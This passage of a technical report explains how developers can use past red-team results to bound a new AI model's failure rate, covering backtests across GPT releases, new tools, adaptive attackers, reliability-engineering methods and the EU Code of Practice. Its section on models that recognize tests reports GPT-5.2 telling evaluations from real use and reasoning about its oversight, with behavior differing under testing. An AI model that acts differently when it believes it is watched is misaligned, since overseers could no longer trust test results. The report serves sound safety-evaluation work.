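OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) applies the simulation to the next release and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It predicts harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies, before other safeguards. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4. If the new forecast were too low by the same factor, the real rate would be about 97. A backtest can thus show how far to widen the next estimate even when it can't supply a bound. The method can't measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

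### What a handful of releases can support

It is tempting to take the largest past implied Γ as the limit for the next release. Suppose that every change of model, past or future, is equally likely to bring the largest rise. The chance that the next one exceeds all n past ones is then

1 ÷ (n + 1).

The chance is 50% with one past change, as in the running example, and 25% with three, as for Gemma. A developer would need 19 past changes to reduce it to 5%, and few have that many comparable models. The formula also doesn't show how far the next rise would exceed the others.

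These odds assume that the next change is like the earlier ones. A developer that replaces its method of safety training, or gives its model the ability to browse the web, has less reason to assume this. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had no failures on extremism, but GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the time. OpenAI says that the performance declines in most categories were not statistically significant, so this may be partly chance. On hate speech, the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%, but OpenAI traced the increase to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. An analyst should read some of the failures behind a large implied Γ before attributing it to a change in the model.

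The nine categories of disallowed content give 27 changes, but counting categories separately doesn't add releases. All nine categories at one release share the same training and users, so if something goes wrong in training, several may rise together, as happened at GPT-5.1. Having 10,000 attacks on only four models poses the same problem.

Pooling models from different developers gives more changes from one model to another. The studies of Gemma, of the four multimodal families, of Anthropic's models and of AI agents give overall failure rates for 18 such changes. The rate rose in eight, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. It more than doubled in four of the eight rises, and in two of those it rose by a factor of more than 2.6.

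These 18 are not a random sample of what could happen to the developer's next model. Researchers may be more likely to publish a surprising rise than an uneventful release. Most of the old rates were also far higher than 0.38%, and a rate that starts at 40% can't triple. OpenAI's rarer failures changed more. Four of the 27 rose by a factor of more than 2.6, though small counts exaggerate some of those rises. The gaps between the compared versions also vary. For GPT, Li and colleagues compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5 and skip the versions in between, so the difference may combine several smaller changes. A developer's backtest should compare versions that are as far apart as those in its forecast.

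The largest pooled rise, a ratio of 3.4 for GPT, is uncertain because it rests on only five failures in 80 runs for the old model and 17 in 80 for the new one. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 8.8. The largest of many noisy ratios also tends to be too high, because chance helped make it the largest. The true rise for GPT may therefore be smaller than 3.4, although the rise for a future model could still be larger than that.

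A backtest is better at ruling out a benchmark than at confirming one. In the running example, a single change showed that the benchmark for scale can be too low, if the measured rates are close to the true ones. The benchmark for task family passed, but a Γ of 5 would also have covered all 18 pooled changes except the fall to zero, so passing is weak evidence that the benchmark is high enough. The developer can still use the pooled values to judge its breaking point of 2.6. Two of the 18 changes were rises larger than that, and covering the larger one would take a Γ of 3.4, which puts the upper limit on the new model's failure rate at 1.3%.

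## What the bound leaves out and what to retest

A Γ of 3.4 would have covered every rise in the pooled comparisons of past models, but some changes between models have no precedent. No finite Γ can cover a kind of case absent from the old tests, so the developer has to test such cases directly.

### New abilities and tools

OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator, a behavior that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Nobody could have estimated the rate of this behavior from the records of earlier models. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of their simulated conversations for unfamiliar misbehavior could have caught it before release. They consider this evidence encouraging but limited, because it concerns one fairly common behavior. They also warn that old conversations may not draw out failures that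 depend on a new ability.

A new tool is easier to spot than a new behavior, because the analyst can list the tools, languages and kinds of input that the new model will handle and count the old attempts for each. Suppose the new model in the running example can browse the web, none of the old ones could, and 5% of attacks will use the browser. With no evidence about those attacks, the analyst can't rule out a failure rate of 100% on them, which would put the overall rate above 5%.

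The developer can still use the old results for the other 95% of attacks and test only the new part. At a Γ of 2, with sampling error included, the other attacks add at most

95% × 0.96% = 0.91%

to the failure rate. That leaves 0.09 percentage points for browser attacks, so at most about 1.8% of them may succeed. Around 170 browser attacks without a success would establish this with 95% confidence. If one succeeded, the developer would need about 270.

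Testing an unreleased model with access to live systems can be dangerous, because the model could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. To check the realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no additional resources. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

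### A model larger than all earlier ones

Suppose instead that the new model's large variant is bigger than anything the developer has tested. In the running example, 70% of attacks would then have no match in the source data. The analyst could restore the matches by removing scale from the covariates, but size would then be a hidden factor, and the old results don't show how much going beyond their range of sizes could matter. Extrapolating from a trend line fitted to smaller models adds another assumption, and the early Llama models showed how far safety training can move a model off the trend.

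The remedy is to test the large variant itself, and the old results barely reduce the number of attempts needed. At a Γ of 2, the small variant adds at most 0.29 percentage points to the overall rate, so the large variant could fail up to 1.02% of the time. Showing that its failure rate is no higher than that takes 293 attempts without a failure, compared with 299 if the developer ignored the old results.

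### Attackers who adapt after release

A new attack method can become popular while a model is still in service. If it succeeded 20% of the time, it would need to make up only about 3% of attacks to raise the running example's failure rate from 0.38% to 1%. The warning sign is a failure rate that rises while the model stays the same.

Replaying old attacks won't reveal this weakness, as Mitra's tests of Gemma 3 showed. Testers therefore have to search for new attacks on each new model and repeat the search after release. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly agree to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective. Even a thorough search only covers methods that exist on the day of the test, so any estimate needs to include the test date.

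### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Judging by its reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

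This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it usually reasons about it. A separate monitor found reasoning about how the model was being overseen in 62–76% of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and in 0.12% of real conversations. Awareness also seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated use.

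If recognizing a test affects how often a model fails, recognition is a hidden factor with almost no overlap between tests and real use. GPT-5.2 classified at most 1.1% of transcripts from each kind of test as real, compared with 94.6% of real conversations, so transcripts it classified as real were at least 86 times as common in real use. A Γ of 86 would put the upper limit in the running example at about 25%. Γ would be infinite for the kinds of test in which GPT-5.2 flagged every transcript as a test.

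The gap may be smaller for attacks than for ordinary use, because a real attack may look much like a tester's. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were informally trying out the model. However, none of the tests in this comparison measured resistance to attacks. A backtest can't settle the matter either, because it compares tests with other tests. If every generation behaves better under testing by the same factor, that factor cancels out of every implied Γ.

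The developer can check by having the new model continue real conversations. In OpenAI's simulations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Outside testers can rarely access private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

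### Fresh tests or old results

In the running example, 300 fresh attempts drawn from the expected mix, with no failures, would put the one-sided 95% limit at about 1.0%, just within what the developer accepts. A thousand attempts with four failures would put it at 0.91%. But a good model can fail a small test by bad luck. The table gives the chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.38%:

| Fresh attempts | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing |
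|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 95% |

The old results give a limit of 0.48% times Γ, which reaches 0.91% at a Γ of 1.9. If a developer can't rule out hidden changes that would push Γ above 1.9, 1,000 new attempts with four failures would give a lower limit than the 10,000 old ones. When attacks are automated, 2,000 attempts are easy to run, so there is little reason to rely on a debatable Γ.

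Fresh tests remove the uncertainty about the model, but the testers still choose the requests and carry out the attacks, so the developer needs a Γ for how real attackers will differ from them. With a limit of 0.91%, the breaking point is only 1.1. Allowing for a Γ of 2 would require a limit of 0.5%, which takes about 7,000 attempts if the true rate is 0.38%.

Old results are most useful when new tests take a lot of work or failures are very rare. If each attempt takes an expert a full day, 300 attempts take more than one person's working year. If the acceptable rate is one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure, while logs from earlier models may already contain millions of conversations. Simulation can also miss even rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a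 simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterward, which is another use of reweighting.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by using a few fresh results to predict the others. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Their method, BenchPress, estimates these two numbers from a new model's available scores and uses them to predict its missing scores. They tested it on 27 models, using only scores from before each model's release plus five of the model's own. The median error was 4.83 points.

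That is accurate enough to decide which capability tests are worth running, but it doesn't solve the red-teaming problem. The scores come mostly from tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge, and resistance to attacks may not follow the same pattern. An error of 4.83 points is also about 13 times the running example's adjusted rate. A similar method for red-teaming would need results for many models on many task families, but the developer has only four models and two task families.

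### How reliability engineers replace old software

Engineers face a similar problem when they replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The old system may have run for years without failing, while the new one is supposed to be better but has little record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, combine the old system's record with a few tests of the new system and a stated level of confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

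Their method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. Few people could justify a complete prior for two systems and the relationship between them. Littlewood and colleagues therefore ask for only two statements:

probability that the old system's failure rate is at most p = 1 − α

probability that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's = c.

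Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the highest expected failure rate for the new system. Before any tests, and if c is larger than α, that rate is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p).

The formula is very pessimistic. There is a probability of at least c − α that the old system's failure rate is at most p and the new system is no worse. The formula assumes that the new system fails at a rate of exactly p in that case and always fails otherwise. If the new system passes a few tests, it can't be one that always fails, so the worst case becomes a mediocre system that passed by luck.

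In the running example, the developer is 95% confident that the old models' failure rate on the new mix is at most 0.48%, so p is 0.48% and α is 5%. For c, the developer might claim 90%. The pooled comparisons support less, since the failure rate did not rise in 10 of the 18 changes, or 56%. Applying the method of Littlewood and colleagues gives these worst-case expected failure rates:

| Fresh attempts, no failures | 90% confident the new model is no worse | 56% confident |
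|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.50% | 0.57% |

Without tests, confidence in the new model provides almost no assurance, because the method doesn't limit how bad the model could be if that confidence is misplaced. Choosing a value of Γ sets such a limit, but someone has to justify the choice. After 300 attempts without a failure, the developer's level of confidence hardly matters. These figures are averages over the remaining uncertainty, so they aren't comparable with the 95% limits elsewhere. The formulas also assume that the tests find no failures, but at a true failure rate of 0.38%, the developer has only a 32% chance of seeing none in 300 attempts.

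No number of clean tests can bring the expected rate below 0.48%, because the developer never claimed that the old models were better than that. Littlewood and colleagues can remove this floor by including a probability that the old system never fails. That may be reasonable for simple shutdown software, but the developer can't do the same because its old models have already failed 110 times.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's whole distribution of plausible failure rates as the prior for the new one, even when an engineer is certain that the new system is no worse. The resulting estimates are too optimistic once clean test results come in, although the choice looks cautious. In one of their examples, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure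 rate of 0.9 per 100,000 demands, while the cautious method gives 2.6. The multilevel models that suit grouped red-team data make a related assumption, because they treat the next AI model as a draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

The justification for the confidence c depends on what changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system can fail only where the old one would have failed, unless the monitor itself causes failures. For AI, the equivalent is a filter that blocks some of an unchanged model's replies. Retraining the model offers no such guarantee, because it can fix some failures and create others. Salako and colleagues note that bug fixes, similarly, sometimes introduce new bugs.

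They also found that a longer clean record for the old system can eventually count against the new one. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in one city without a fatal accident and is about to move to another. More safe miles in the first city at first reduce the number needed in the second, but beyond a few hundred million miles they increase it. This happens because the engineers' stated beliefs allow that the car could be extremely safe in the first city and dangerous in the second, and a near-perfect record in the first makes that combination more likely relative to the others. A long record therefore can't replace an argument that the two situations are alike.

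All these calculations treat tests as independent, which is doubtful when many attacks are variations on one idea. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) account for doubts about independence when deriving cautious limits for failure-free tests.

### What the rules allow

Some engineering standards hardly allow old evidence to carry over. According to Salako and colleagues, the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. The EU's Code of Practice is more flexible. It allows some earlier assessments of the same model not to be repeated, and it has a separate route for a different model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

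The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know it well and have no good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
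- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other good reason to think that it has risen.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

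The condition on scores excludes most clearly more capable successors, so this route mainly helps smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. The third condition concerns known differences, not the unknown ones that a sensitivity analysis addresses. The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as missing information about the reference model or measurement errors, but it doesn't explain how to calculate that margin. A Γ with a stated justification would be one way to do so.

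These rules have a narrow scope. The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs who led the drafting said they assumed the relevant chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them for general-purpose models in August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

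The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but developers set many of their own criteria for testing at other times. They must describe and justify the "trigger points" for lighter tests. These points can depend on time, the computing power used in training, who has access or what tools the model can use. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) interprets the Code as requiring more extensive tests depending on the results of the lighter ones. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe models in its example of a developer's safety framework. Evidence from real use can also inform the assessment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how developers could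 use information gathered after a model's release.

### What to report

Anyone who uses old results to support a claim about a new model should report the following figures, along with the definition of failure, the judge, the expected mix of attacks and the dates of the tests. The right-hand column shows the running example with the browser added, so its rates apply to the 95% of attacks that don't use the browser.

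| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| Adjusted rate | 0.38%, or 0.48% with sampling error |
| Breaking point for a 1% limit | 2.6, or 2.1 with sampling error |
| Robustness value | 7%, or just under 6% with sampling error |
| Benchmarks used | Task family: Γ of 5, upper bound 1.9%. Model scale: Γ of 1.33, upper bound 0.51% |
| Implied Γ from past releases | 1.5 (rise), from one change of generation. Largest rise in 18 changes at other developers: 3.4 |
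| Cases outside the bound | Browser attacks, 5% of the expected total, with no old results. Attack methods invented after the tests. Any change in behavior when the model recognizes a test |

The two benchmarks lead to opposite decisions, so the developer should also explain why the hidden factors are more likely to resemble one than the other. After the release, the developer can measure the real failure rate with the same judge and add the new implied Γ to its record.
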